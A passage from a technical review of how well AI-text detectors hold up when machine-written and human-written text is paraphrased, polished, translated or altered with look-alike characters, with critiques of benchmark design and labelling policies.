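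- **Sample sizes.** A report should give the number of human and machine texts in each test, and the number of human texts used to set the threshold. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only where it expects at least 25 false positives, which means 2,500 human texts for a 1% target. The quality of the labels matters as well. When Ozaman checked 52 of his human passages after finishing the benchmark, he judged only 33 of them valid, mostly because the others were broken or cut short.
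- **Errors by class.** False-positive and true-positive rates for every dataset show which mistakes a detector makes, and they let readers check the other scores. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* reports a balanced accuracy of 81.1% on a set of academic texts, but its own error rates for human and machine texts imply 86.1%. The importance of each error depends on the use. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends keeping false positives low when the aim is to find any AI involvement at all.
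- **The source of the threshold.** *READER* (2026) gives each older detector the threshold that maximises its accuracy on the test set. This is generous to the competition, but a user without labelled test texts couldn't find those thresholds. A report should state which texts determined the threshold and what false-positive rate it produced on each test, since a 1% target may not hold on new text.
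- **Seeds.** Each encoder needs several training runs, with the spread reported on unfamiliar text and at the false-positive rate that matters. If the final detector averages several runs, the scores of the single runs should appear too.
- **Intervals.** Readers need to know which uncertainties an interval includes. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), for example, states that its intervals cover variation in the test sample but not in fitting the method. For a claim about new thresholds, the bootstrap should reset the threshold in every sample, as Shill and Nandi's does.
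- **The unmodified baseline.** Any test on rewritten text should include the same detector's scores on the original human and machine texts. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrased text, lists this comparison as a control that future versions should add, because without it a detector may be responding to signs of paraphrasing instead of machine authorship.

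## Tests that rewrite only the machine-written text

People often edit machine-written text before anyone checks it, either to improve it or to hide where it came from. To measure how this affects a detector, researchers usually test it twice, first on human texts and the original machine texts, then on the same human texts and rewritten versions of the machine texts. They attribute the difference in scores to the rewriting.

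The human texts stay the same in these tests, so the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold does too. Rewriting can change only the share of machine texts that the detector catches, and any drop in that share lowers balanced accuracy by half as much. If a detector catches 95% of the originals and 80% of the rewrites, its balanced accuracy drops by 7.5 points. A detector can also do well on these tests by recognising traces of the rewriting program instead of machine authorship. Only a test that also rewrites the human texts can distinguish these two cases.

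### Light and heavy rewriting

Baidya and colleagues ran this test on all five of their encoders, using the detectors trained on HC3. They took 200 machine answers from each dataset and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite them lightly, then rewrite the results more heavily. The machine answers in ELI5 came from Mistral-7B, although they describe all the originals as ChatGPT's. The table gives each detector's AUROC against 200 human answers.

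| Encoder | HC3: original | Light | Heavy | ELI5: original | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.876 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.871 |
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.897 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

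Five encoders were each tested on two datasets, and light rewriting made the text easier to detect in nine of the ten cases, though some of the increases were tiny, such as RoBERTa's on HC3. Baidya and colleagues say detection improved "without exception", but DistilBERT's AUROC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.951. They suggest that the rewriter adds its own patterns to the original ones. That is plausible, but this design can't separate that effect from better detection of machine authorship.

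Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC of every encoder except DeBERTa. On HC3, RoBERTa lost 0.028, BERT and ELECTRA about 0.085 each, and DistilBERT 0.133. DistilBERT lost the most partly because it started so high. It ended at about the same AUROC as ELECTRA, which had started almost 0.05 lower.

RoBERTa's advantage disappears on ELI5, where its AUROC fell by 0.069, more than BERT's (0.054) or ELECTRA's (0.057), and ended below both. With 200 texts per class, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the order of the four encoders on ELI5 could easily be due to chance. RoBERTa's lead on heavily rewritten HC3 text is at least 0.06, which is less likely to be due to chance. Baidya and colleagues' claim that RoBERTa is the most resistant encoder therefore holds for one of their two datasets.

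DeBERTa's results need separate treatment. Its ELI5 scores can't measure the effect of rewriting because it was already at chance on the originals. On HC3 it finished slightly above where it started, but its starting score is suspicious too. On the full HC3 test its AUROC was 0.991. In this smaller test, human texts had an average score of 0.23, so roughly 23% of them probably scored close to 1, as nearly all the machine texts did. If the order within that group were random, AUROC would be

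$$1 - \frac{0.23}{2} = 0.885,$$

which is the score it got. Rounded scores could produce this, as they could on ELI5. DeBERTa also caught 91% of the heavily rewritten HC3 texts at a threshold of 0.5, down from 100%, so rewriting did hide some text from it despite the rise in AUROC.

At that threshold, the other encoders caught fewer texts after heavy rewriting too:

| Encoder | HC3: original | Heavy | ELI5: original | Heavy |
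|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 100% | 91% | 99% | 90.5% |
| ELECTRA | 100% | 89% | 98% | 88.5% |
| BERT | 100% | 87% | 93% | 85% |
| DistilBERT | 99.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 64.5% |

Baidya and colleagues' own figures suggest that, for most encoders, heavy rewriting leaves few machine texts with scores near 0.5, although they conclude that it pushes texts towards this uncertain region. Let $e$ be the gap between a rewritten text's score and 1. For BERT on HC3, $e$ averages 0.130 and $e^2$, derived from the published squared errors, averages 0.127, so $e(1-e)$ averages only about 0.003. Any text that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 has an $e(1-e)$ of at least 0.09, so at most 4% of the texts can lie in that range. Most of the 13% that escaped detection must therefore have scored below 0.1. The same calculation gives less than 5% in the middle range for RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa on HC3, though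 DistilBERT's scores may be more spread out.

So most rewritten texts kept a score near 1, while a minority dropped almost to 0. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would recover few of the low-scoring texts. A useful follow-up would check whether the encoders missed the same texts and whether those texts were sound rewrites. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may well garble an answer on its second pass, and Baidya and colleagues do not report checking the quality of its output.

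Rewriting also lowers AUROC no more than a change of generator can. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote its own answers to ELI5 questions, RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.858 and BERT's was 0.876, both slightly lower than for Mistral's answers after Qwen had heavily rewritten them. On HC3, however, BERT did worse on the rewrites (0.879) than on Qwen's own answers (0.917). Heavy rewriting by a small model may mostly replace one generator's style with another's.

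### Translations, summaries and paraphrases

The harder part of HC3 Plus consists of translations, summaries and paraphrases that ChatGPT made from human-written sources, although later papers often describe them as rewritten AI text. Comparing a detector's results on these texts with its results on ordinary questions and answers therefore compares two tasks. It doesn't show how rewriting a given machine-written text affects its detection.

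*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* reports balanced accuracy on both parts for base-sized encoders, with one fixed threshold for each detector:

| Encoder | Questions and answers | Translations, summaries and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.3% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa | 99.5% | 86.6% |

Both detectors' scores drop by 12 to 13 points, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.6. The English training data in *HC3 Plus* includes 95,745 texts of this kind, so the detectors had probably trained on such texts, and unfamiliarity isn't the likely cause of the drop.

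The original results suggest that most of the difficulty comes from translation. The collection's makers trained one RoBERTa on HC3 alone and another on HC3 Plus, and reported accuracy by task:

| RoBERTa trained on | Questions and answers | Translation | Summaries | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 99.4% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 83.0% |
| HC3 Plus | 98.8% | 71.4% | 99.2% | 96.5% |

Detectors trained on the right kind of text identify machine-written summaries and paraphrases almost perfectly but score only 71.4% on translations. Translators have far fewer choices than summary writers about what to include and how to phrase it. HC3 Plus found that ChatGPT's translations were much closer to human translations than its summaries were to human summaries.

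The kind of error also varies with the type of text. A RoBERTa detector released with the original HC3 flagged only 1% of human news summaries but missed 58% of ChatGPT's. On translations from German, it flagged 34% of the human texts and only 46% of the machine ones. A lower threshold might catch more of the machine summaries, but on the translations the two rates are so close that the detector's scores do little to separate human from machine text at the threshold used.

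*DeBERTa-ConPara* found a different order among large encoders on the same harder texts, with balanced accuracies of 83.5% for DeBERTa-v3, 81.4% for BERT and 72.4% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa is nine points behind BERT here but slightly ahead of it in the other comparison. Thresholds may explain part of this difference. Choosing the best threshold for these texts would have raised DeBERTa's score by 3 points and that of one other version of the detector by almost 14. On the other benchmarks, choosing the best threshold would have added less than a point.

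Extra training on paraphrases, which the *DeBERTa-ConPara* team left out of their final detector, had mixed effects here too. The most helpful variant raised balanced accuracy on the harder HC3 Plus texts from 84.0% to 85.5% but lowered it on MAGE from 93.2% to 90.1%. The researchers suggest that training a detector to ignore differences in wording may also train it to ignore the differences that reveal machine-written text.

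### Paraphrases in MAGE

*MAGE* builds its paraphrase test from four datasets absent from training, taking 200 human texts from each and adding machine versions written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 then paraphrases every text one sentence at a time. The original human texts form the human class, and all paraphrases count as machine-written, including those of human texts.

Shen and colleagues compared their RoBERTa-large with MAGE's Longformer on this test. They used scores on familiar text as the baseline, but the same unfamiliar text before paraphrasing is a fairer one. The table gives AUROC for all three sets of text.

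| Detector | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Unfamiliar text, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.982 | 0.969 | 0.782 |
| Longformer | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Both detectors score about 0.19 lower on the paraphrased text than on the unfamiliar text. Shen and colleagues point out that RoBERTa takes the lead under paraphrasing, where a longer input should have helped Longformer. But RoBERTa was already ahead on the unfamiliar text, by the same margin of about 0.03. Its lead therefore shows that it transfers better to new text, and there is no sign that either encoder resists paraphrasing better.

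The loss from paraphrasing looks much worse at a usable threshold. At its original threshold, Longformer wrongly flagged almost half of the human texts. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, it flagged 11% of them. At that setting, it caught 84% of the machine texts before paraphrasing and 37% afterwards, and balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% to 62.9%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of rewriting only the machine text, because the machine class contains paraphrased human writing. If a detector classifies some of that writing as human, the benchmark counts this as an error.

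### Cleaning up altered characters

RAID, the largest of the public benchmarks, includes changes that leave the wording alone. Some replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and others insert zero-width spaces. Readers can't see the difference, but the tokenizer breaks an altered word into many small pieces, so the encoder receives a familiar word as an unfamiliar sequence. In a sample tested in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, look-alike letters increased the number of tokens by a factor of 3.4 for BERT, 4.0 for RoBERTa and 4.1 for DeBERTa.

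The team wrote a cleanup program that maps look-alike characters back to ordinary letters, removes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces. They then varied separately whether it cleaned the training texts and whether it cleaned the test texts. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR for DeBERTa-v3-large, without handcrafted features, on RAID's hidden test set.

| Training texts | Test texts | All of RAID | Unaltered | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces | Paraphrase |
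|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw | cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 89.6% |
| raw | raw | 93.8% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% | 88.9% |
| cleaned | cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 83.1% |
| cleaned | raw | 79.5% | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 82.8% |

Cleaning helps at test time because it undoes these changes exactly. The detector then scores the original text, so its detection rates for both kinds of alteration match the rate for unaltered text.

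Cleaning the training texts removes useful examples. RAID contains each human article in twelve versions, one unaltered and eleven altered. Cleaning makes the versions with look-alike letters, zero-width spaces or extra ordinary spaces identical to the unaltered one, so the usual removal of duplicates deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 remained. A detector trained on the remaining texts has no examples of altered characters to learn from, and if the test texts aren't cleaned, it misses nearly all of those with zero-width spaces.

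Cleaning at test time helps in only two of RAID's twelve categories because only those two involve changes that strongly affect the tokenizer and that the program can reverse. Cleaning can't recover the original wording of a paraphrase or restore a deleted article. It can remove extra ordinary spaces, but these barely affected this detector even before cleaning. When the detector was trained on raw text, cleaning the test texts lowered detection by 0.1 to 0.2 points in nine of the twelve categories.

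The zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a different tokenizer, showed the same pattern. Cleaning raised its AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alike letters. In the other ten categories, its AUROC changed by 0.025 or less. The effect is therefore much more likely to come from the altered characters than from a quirk of DeBERTa.

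Each row in the table comes from one training run, and three runs of an earlier version differed by almost 11 points on this measure. The drops to 11% and 1% are far larger than that, but the two-point advantage of raw over cleaned training on clean test texts is well within that range. Raw training also left the detector with more RAID texts to learn from, so altered characters may not explain all of raw training's advantage.

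Anyone running an existing detector on English text can add such a cleanup step without retraining. The step would need changes for other languages, since converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would damage ordinary Kazakh or Russian text.

The best configuration is still weakest on paraphrased text, the only category where its detection rate falls below 96%. It misses 10% of paraphrased texts, compared with 3% of unaltered ones. With a looser threshold that flags 5% of human texts, the difference almost disappears (98.3% of paraphrased texts detected, against 99.0% of unaltered ones). Training on more altered text helped little. Using the full RAID training set, which has about six times as many balanced texts as the team's whole mixed corpus, raised TPR at 1% FPR by only half a point on RAID and lowered it by 3.4 points on MAGE.

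### Commercial rewriting tools

Academic tests mostly use general-purpose models as rewriters, but companies also sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Rewriters trained or steered to evade a detector generally reduce detection more than plain paraphrasing does.

A test on rewritten text also assumes that the rewrite still says the same thing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested this for 11 commercial tools in October 2026. Their program checked whether each number, date, name and quoted passage in the source text survived. Depending on the tool, rewriting changed or removed at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the 20 documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted passages, many of which were sample phrases and not anyone's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.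 Two AI systems, but no human annotators, validated the program, and 20 documents per tool leave wide margins of error.

It is unclear whether tools that evaded detectors better preserved fewer details, because the rank correlation was −0.46 with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.08. A rewrite that evades detection but changes the facts doesn't show that a detector fails on text with the same meaning. The similarity scores that researchers often use to filter paraphrases can miss a changed date or name.

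The audit also tested how well five detectors distinguish human-written US government texts from AI-written versions and from rewrites of those versions by an open 12-billion-parameter humanizer. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.567 on the AI versions to 0.688 on the rewrites, and Binoculars and the 2019 GPT-2 classifier also improved. Baidya and colleagues saw a similar effect with light rewriting, but here the starting scores were so close to chance that the increase is little evidence of robustness. RADAR, a RoBERTa-large detector trained against a paraphraser, fell from 0.717 to 0.650. The results don't show how well an encoder fine-tuned on such texts would perform, because Wang and colleagues did not train one.

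### Encoder gaps and dataset gaps

Several differences between encoders remain after rewriting, but they mostly existed beforehand. *DeBERTa-ConPara* provides the clearest example. The table shows TPR at 1% FPR on RAID for its three large encoders, all trained on raw text and tested on cleaned text.

| Encoder | Unaltered texts | All of RAID |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 90.5% |
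| RoBERTa | 69.7% | 71.2% |

DeBERTa scores 27 points higher than RoBERTa on unaltered text, while the alterations as a whole change no encoder's score by more than 2 points. RoBERTa does poorly on some kinds of writing. Its AUROC is almost perfect on recipes (0.9996) but only 0.656 on scientific abstracts. On books, it detects 99% of machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate but 35% at a 1% rate.

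In that study, DeBERTa therefore keeps its lead over RoBERTa after rewriting, both on RAID and on the harder texts in HC3 Plus. In the study by Baidya and colleagues, RoBERTa keeps its lead after heavy rewriting, but only on HC3. Because different encoders lead in the two studies, the results can't both reflect a general resistance to rewriting. Differences in training data and procedure are a more likely cause.

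Most of the remaining gaps between encoders are smaller than the gaps between datasets. On heavily rewritten ELI5 text, the four usable encoders are within 0.03 AUROC of one another, while RoBERTa's score differs by 0.09 between HC3 and ELI5. BERT and RoBERTa are 0.6 points apart on the harder HC3 Plus texts, but RoBERTa's accuracy there ranges from 71% on translations to 99% on summaries. Small encoders can also do well. Thorat and Caines note that the best team in a 2025 detection contest based on RAID used DistilRoBERTa, which has 82 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as RoBERTa-large. For someone who expects rewritten text, these results give more reason to train on the right kinds of text and clean up altered characters than to switch encoders.

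## Tests that also rewrite human text

People often use AI to change their own writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to edit, translate or otherwise work on the user's own text. A detector that responds to traces of the editing program may flag such text along with text written entirely by a model. Tests that rewrite only machine text, such as those by Baidya and colleagues, can't show whether a detector makes this mistake.

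Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, ran the opposite one-sided test, polishing only human text. Five language models edited 300 human texts, with instructions that ranged from "extremely minor" changes to major ones. GLTR, a 2019 zero-shot detector that checks how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged 6.8% of the originals but 40.9% of the texts with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o. Heavier polishing didn't always lead to more flags. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts whether the models were told to change 1% of the words or 75%.

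These results show that polishing human text can cause false accusations, but not whether a detector can still tell polished human text from polished machine text. Testing this requires altering both kinds of text.

### Four versions of each text

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts, 600 each from BBC news, Reddit stories and general web pages. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each produced three more versions of every text: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own new text. For the rewrites, the models were prompted to keep the meaning but use different words, with no mention of evading detection.

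Perrone and Romano ran five detectors, without retraining them, on all 23,400 texts. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of the original human texts. Each cell below gives the share of texts flagged, then the AUROC against the original human texts.

| Detector | Direct machine text | Machine text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% / 0.990 | 78.3% / 0.971 | 30.8% / 0.874 |
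| Binoculars | 93.5% / 0.983 | 83.0% / 0.952 | 15.1% / 0.666 |
| RADAR | 66.8% / 0.913 | 64.6% / 0.903 | 12.2% / 0.596 |
| RoBERTa (ready-made) | 1.9% / 0.569 | 1.6% / 0.538 | 2.5% / 0.586 |
| BERT (ready-made) | 0.1% / 0.210 | 0.2% / 0.233 | 1.2% / 0.453 |

The results of Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and RADAR depend on both whether a human or a machine wrote the original text and whether it was rewritten. They flag rewritten human text far less often than rewritten machine text, but 12 to 31 times as often as the human originals. Fast-DetectGPT is the most sensitive to rewriting, scoring a rewritten human text above an untouched one in 87% of pairs.

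The BERT and RoBERTa detectors show no drop because they caught almost nothing to begin with, which is another floor effect. BERT's AUROC on direct machine text is 0.210, meaning it usually scores human text as more likely to be machine-written than the machine text. On rewritten human text its AUROC rises to 0.453, which is closer to chance but still below it. Both detectors are 2023 checkpoints, so these results don't show how a newly fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa would do.

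The models also rewrote human text more heavily than machine text. On a scale from 0 for identical wording to 1 for completely different wording, the average change was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for machine texts. Perrone and Romano therefore don't attribute the whole gap in detection to who wrote the original. But heavier rewriting replaces more of the human wording, which would normally make a text look more machine-written, so the gap might have been wider if both kinds of text had been rewritten equally heavily. Who wrote the original may also explain why the amount of rewriting differed, since text already in a model's own style needs less change to match it.

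ARB contains the texts needed to compare rewritten human text directly with rewritten machine text, but Perrone and Romano report every AUROC against the original human texts.

### One-sided and two-sided scores

Shill and Nandi make that direct comparison. Let $S$ be a detector's score, $H$ and $M$ the unaltered human and machine texts, and $H_a$ and $M_a$ the same texts after an alteration $a$. The usual one-sided test and their two-sided test are then

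$$\text{AUROC}_1(a) = \text{AUROC}\big(S(H),\, S(M_a)\big)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_2(a) = \text{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\, S(M_a)\big)$$

The two formulas differ only in whether the human texts are altered in the same way as the machine texts. Shill and Nandi calculated both for nine detectors on samples from RAID and DetectRL, each with 1,440 human and 720 machine texts. They tested eleven alterations on RAID and seven on DetectRL, for a total of 162 combinations of detector and alteration.

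In the one-sided test, AUROC rose above its value on unaltered text in 39 of the 162 combinations, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. In the two-sided test, no combination had a significant gain, and 93 had a significant loss. The paper states that every significant one-sided gain on RAID became a significant two-sided loss, but its results show this for only 16 of the 18. In the other two, the two-sided score did not differ significantly from the score on unaltered text.

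The clearest example is a detector based on log-likelihood, which measures how probable a text's words are on average under a language model. Its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts was 0.752. Inserting zero-width spaces into only the machine texts raised it to a near-perfect 0.996, but when the human texts contained these characters too, AUROC was 0.576.

Shill and Nandi explain this by measuring how far an alteration moves each group's scores, taking the original gap between the human and machine averages as one unit. Zero-width spaces moved human texts 2.3 units towards the machine end and machine texts 1.4 units. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, the altered averages are

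$$0 + 2.3 = 2.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 1.4 = 2.4.$$

The one-sided test compares altered machine texts at 2.4 with unaltered human texts at 0, so the gap appears to have more than doubled. The gap between the two altered groups is only 0.1.

At the threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts, log-likelihood flagged 95% of the altered machine texts and 98% of the altered human ones. In the one-sided test, the 95% would look like excellent detection. Balanced accuracy across both sets of altered texts is 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

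Using a better language model can make a detector flag more altered human text as AI-written. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of human texts with added zero-width spaces when it used GPT-Neo and 99.9% when it used a pair of Falcon models, although the Falcon version performed better on unaltered text.

Few honest writers submit text full of zero-width spaces, so these rates don't estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human text in practice. Removing the characters also brought log-likelihood's false-positive rate back to 1%. Polishing by a language model is a more realistic test and is harder to undo. The table shows how polishing affects five of the nine detectors on DetectRL. The last two columns use the threshold that flags 1% of unpolished human texts.

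| Detector | AUROC, unpolished | Only machine text polished | Both polished | Polished human texts flagged | Polished machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 14% | 60% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 13% | 48% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 6% | 22% |
| RADAR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 9% | 33% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 5% | 11% |

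Each detector does worse when only the machine texts are rewritten (the one-sided test), and worse still when the human texts are rewritten too (the two-sided test). RADAR looks almost unaffected in the one-sided test but loses 0.15 in the two-sided test. Binoculars detects fewer machine texts after polishing and flags 14 times as many human texts as intended.

Tests that alter only the machine texts can also exaggerate the damage to a detector. On RAID, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered log-likelihood's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.51 when only the machine texts were changed, but only to 0.73 when the human texts were changed too. On DetectRL, machine translation into another language and back lowered it from 0.91 to 0.25 when only the machine texts were translated, but only to 0.85 when both were. Translating both made all the texts look less machine-like, but changed their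 ranking much less than translating the machine texts alone.

Log-likelihood is still unsafe to use on translated text. At the original threshold, it caught only 1% of the translated machine texts, so reports that give a two-sided AUROC should also give both error rates at that threshold.

### Trained classifiers and zero-shot detectors

Shill and Nandi test seven zero-shot detectors and two trained classifiers, RADAR and a RoBERTa trained on HC3. The two families seem to have opposite weaknesses in one-sided tests. On RAID, replacing words with synonyms lowered AUROC by 0.17 to 0.29 for the zero-shot detectors, 0.03 for RoBERTa and 0.01 for RADAR. Shill and Nandi suggest that trained classifiers respond more to word choice and style, which synonyms leave largely intact, while zero-shot detectors depend on word probabilities.

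Much of this contrast disappears when the human texts also contain synonym substitutions. The zero-shot detectors then lose about 0.02 to 0.09, and the trained ones about 0.01 or 0.02. Zero-shot detectors still do worse at a fixed threshold, where Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%. But RADAR caught only 24% before any alteration, so its greater stability wouldn't make it the better choice on these texts.

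Zero-width spaces produce the most misleading comparison. In the one-sided test on RAID, RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.02, while log-likelihood's rose to nearly 1.00. RoBERTa treated the altered texts as human and log-likelihood treated them as machine-written, whoever wrote them. In the two-sided test, all nine detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.65. The one-sided scores reflect which way each detector errs on strange characters more than how well it recognises machine authorship.

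Translation led RADAR to flag many human texts as machine-written, the error that matters most to writers. On DetectRL, its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 after translation into another language and back, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.554. It flagged 43% of the translated machine texts and 37% of the translated human ones. The zero-shot detectors each flagged at most 1% of the translated human texts, but also at most 9% of the translated machine ones.

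Neither family of detectors holds up better under polishing. Of the nine detectors, RADAR had the smallest two-sided loss and RoBERTa the largest. These are the only two trained classifiers, and both were tested as released, so it is hard to say whether training makes a detector more or less robust.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on peer reviews with five levels of AI help, including human reviews that a model had only polished. Their classifiers did not generalise to reviews from language models absent from training. An encoder can learn to treat polished human text as its own category and still generalise poorly to new generators.

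### The right label for polished human writing

In the two-sided tests, a text keeps its original author's label however much a program changes it. ARB instead counts rewritten human text as machine text. Fast-DetectGPT flags 30.8% of these texts, which ARB treats as a detection rate, so the other 69.2% are misses. A school that allows students to polish their essays with AI would call the same 30.8% a false-positive rate.

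This choice can reverse the ranking of detectors. Fast-DetectGPT catches about twice as much rewritten human text as Binoculars, so it looks better if the aim is to find AI wording. If the aim is to find out whether a person or a machine wrote the original, Binoculars is better on all three kinds of text in ARB. Giving rewritten texts their original author's label, balanced accuracy at the published thresholds is

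$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.783 + 0.692) \approx 74\% \quad \text{for Fast-DetectGPT,}$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.830 + 0.849) \approx 84\% \quad \text{for Binoculars.}$$

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) compares several published definitions of machine-generated text and finds that most would cover paraphrases and translations as well as text written from a simple prompt. One definition includes any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". An essay with AI-corrected grammar meets that definition, though few people would call it machine-generated when accusing a student of cheating.

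#### One set of reviews under two policies

Saha and colleagues show that whether a detector's result counts as an error depends on the rule about AI use. Some scientific conferences ban language models in peer review, while others let reviewers use them to polish their own writing. The researchers took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models improve the grammar, flow and clarity without adding content. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled the polished reviews as AI, mixed or human.

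| Label given to polished human reviews | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Mixed | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Human | 74.7% | 10.5% |

If the rules allow polishing and organisers punish only reviews labelled "AI", the detectors have similar error rates, 3.1% and 3.4%. If the rules ban all AI use, every polished review is a violation, and a detector errs when it labels one "human". Pangram misses 74.7% of them and GPTZero 10.5%. GPTZero looks much better under a ban, although it labelled 1% of the unpolished human reviews as AI, while Pangram flagged none.

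Even the people running such a test may not know whether a model has only polished a text. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review, especially when the prompt included the paper under review, set a generous word limit, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of these reviews as AI. A reviewer might honestly believe that the model had only corrected the language. In another condition, models expanded reviewers' key points from an average of 163 words into reviews averaging 679. The researchers counted these reviews as violations but thought "mixed" described them best.

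Estimates of how much text is AI-written also depend on whether human writing edited by AI counts. Pangram's makers reported that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes reviews with substantial human input. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) raises the same objection to an estimate that AI generates almost 11% of articles on large companies' blogs.

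#### Changing the label without changing the text

Thai and colleagues scored several detectors on a mixture of human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts. They counted AI-edited text as AI in one set of labels and as human in another, and calibrated a separate threshold for each set of labels.

| Detector | Edited text counts as AI: accuracy / F1 | Edited text counts as human: accuracy / F1 |
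|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69.1% / 80.5% | 90.6% / 84.4% |
| Binoculars | 68.6% / 81.4% | 31.4% / 47.7% |

Binoculars probably flagged every text as AI under both labellings, even though its scores differed greatly. A program that always answers "AI" has an accuracy equal to the share $p$ of texts that count as AI, and its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This formula gives an F1 of 81.4% for $p = 0.686$ and 47.8% for $p = 0.314$, almost exactly the published scores. The change in accuracy therefore reflects the new class sizes and thresholds that failed to separate AI texts from human ones.

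When edited text counts as AI, Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy is only half a point above that of a program that flags everything. When it counts as human, Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy is 22 points above that of a program that flags nothing. At these thresholds, it detects fully generated text well but can barely distinguish edited text from human writing.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* labels a text as AI if its share of AI-written tokens is at least $\tau$, an adjustable threshold. A text with 30% AI tokens is therefore labeled AI at $\tau = 0.1$ and human at $\tau = 0.5$. To measure this share, the researchers logged each edit as 99 people wrote texts, some alone and some with a language model. For a log-likelihood detector, varying $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.5 changed F1 by 0.07 on the logged texts and by up to 0.8 on another collection.

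The researchers also tried labels based on what the writer had asked the AI to do. Pangram's F1 for individual sentences was 0.85 when every mainly AI-written sentence counted as AI. When the researchers relabeled sentences from polishing requests as acceptable, F1 on the same sentences fell to 0.25 and the false-positive rate rose from 34% to 60%. F1 fell partly because there were fewer violations to find, but the rise in false positives shows that Pangram can't infer the request from the wording.

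#### More than two labels

Counting AI tokens works when each part of a text has a clear author, such as when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. It works less well when a model polishes a person's writing. Thai and colleagues argue that when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the ideas and the wording come from different sources, so no single word has a clear author. They therefore trained EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a human text. They still had to decide how much AI editing a text could contain and count as human. In one version, they inspected examples by hand and counted edits below a distance of 0.03 as human.

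A single score for the amount of AI editing can also hide differences in how texts were edited. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity, so a text with one heavily rewritten passage can get the same score as a text with light edits throughout. A teacher might object to the first and allow the second. *SnapJudge* (2026) trains a detector with separate labels for human, AI-polished and AI-generated text, but its public demo merges the first two and reports only generated text as AI.

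Some evidence suggests that a separate label for edited text reflects real differences in style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts with AI-edited human texts and with fully generated ones. It used a simple classifier with 14 measurements of style, such as vocabulary variety and sentence length, and a version of EditLens built on RoBERTa-large.

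| Comparison | Style measurements, AUROC | EditLens on RoBERTa-large, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human or AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.71 |

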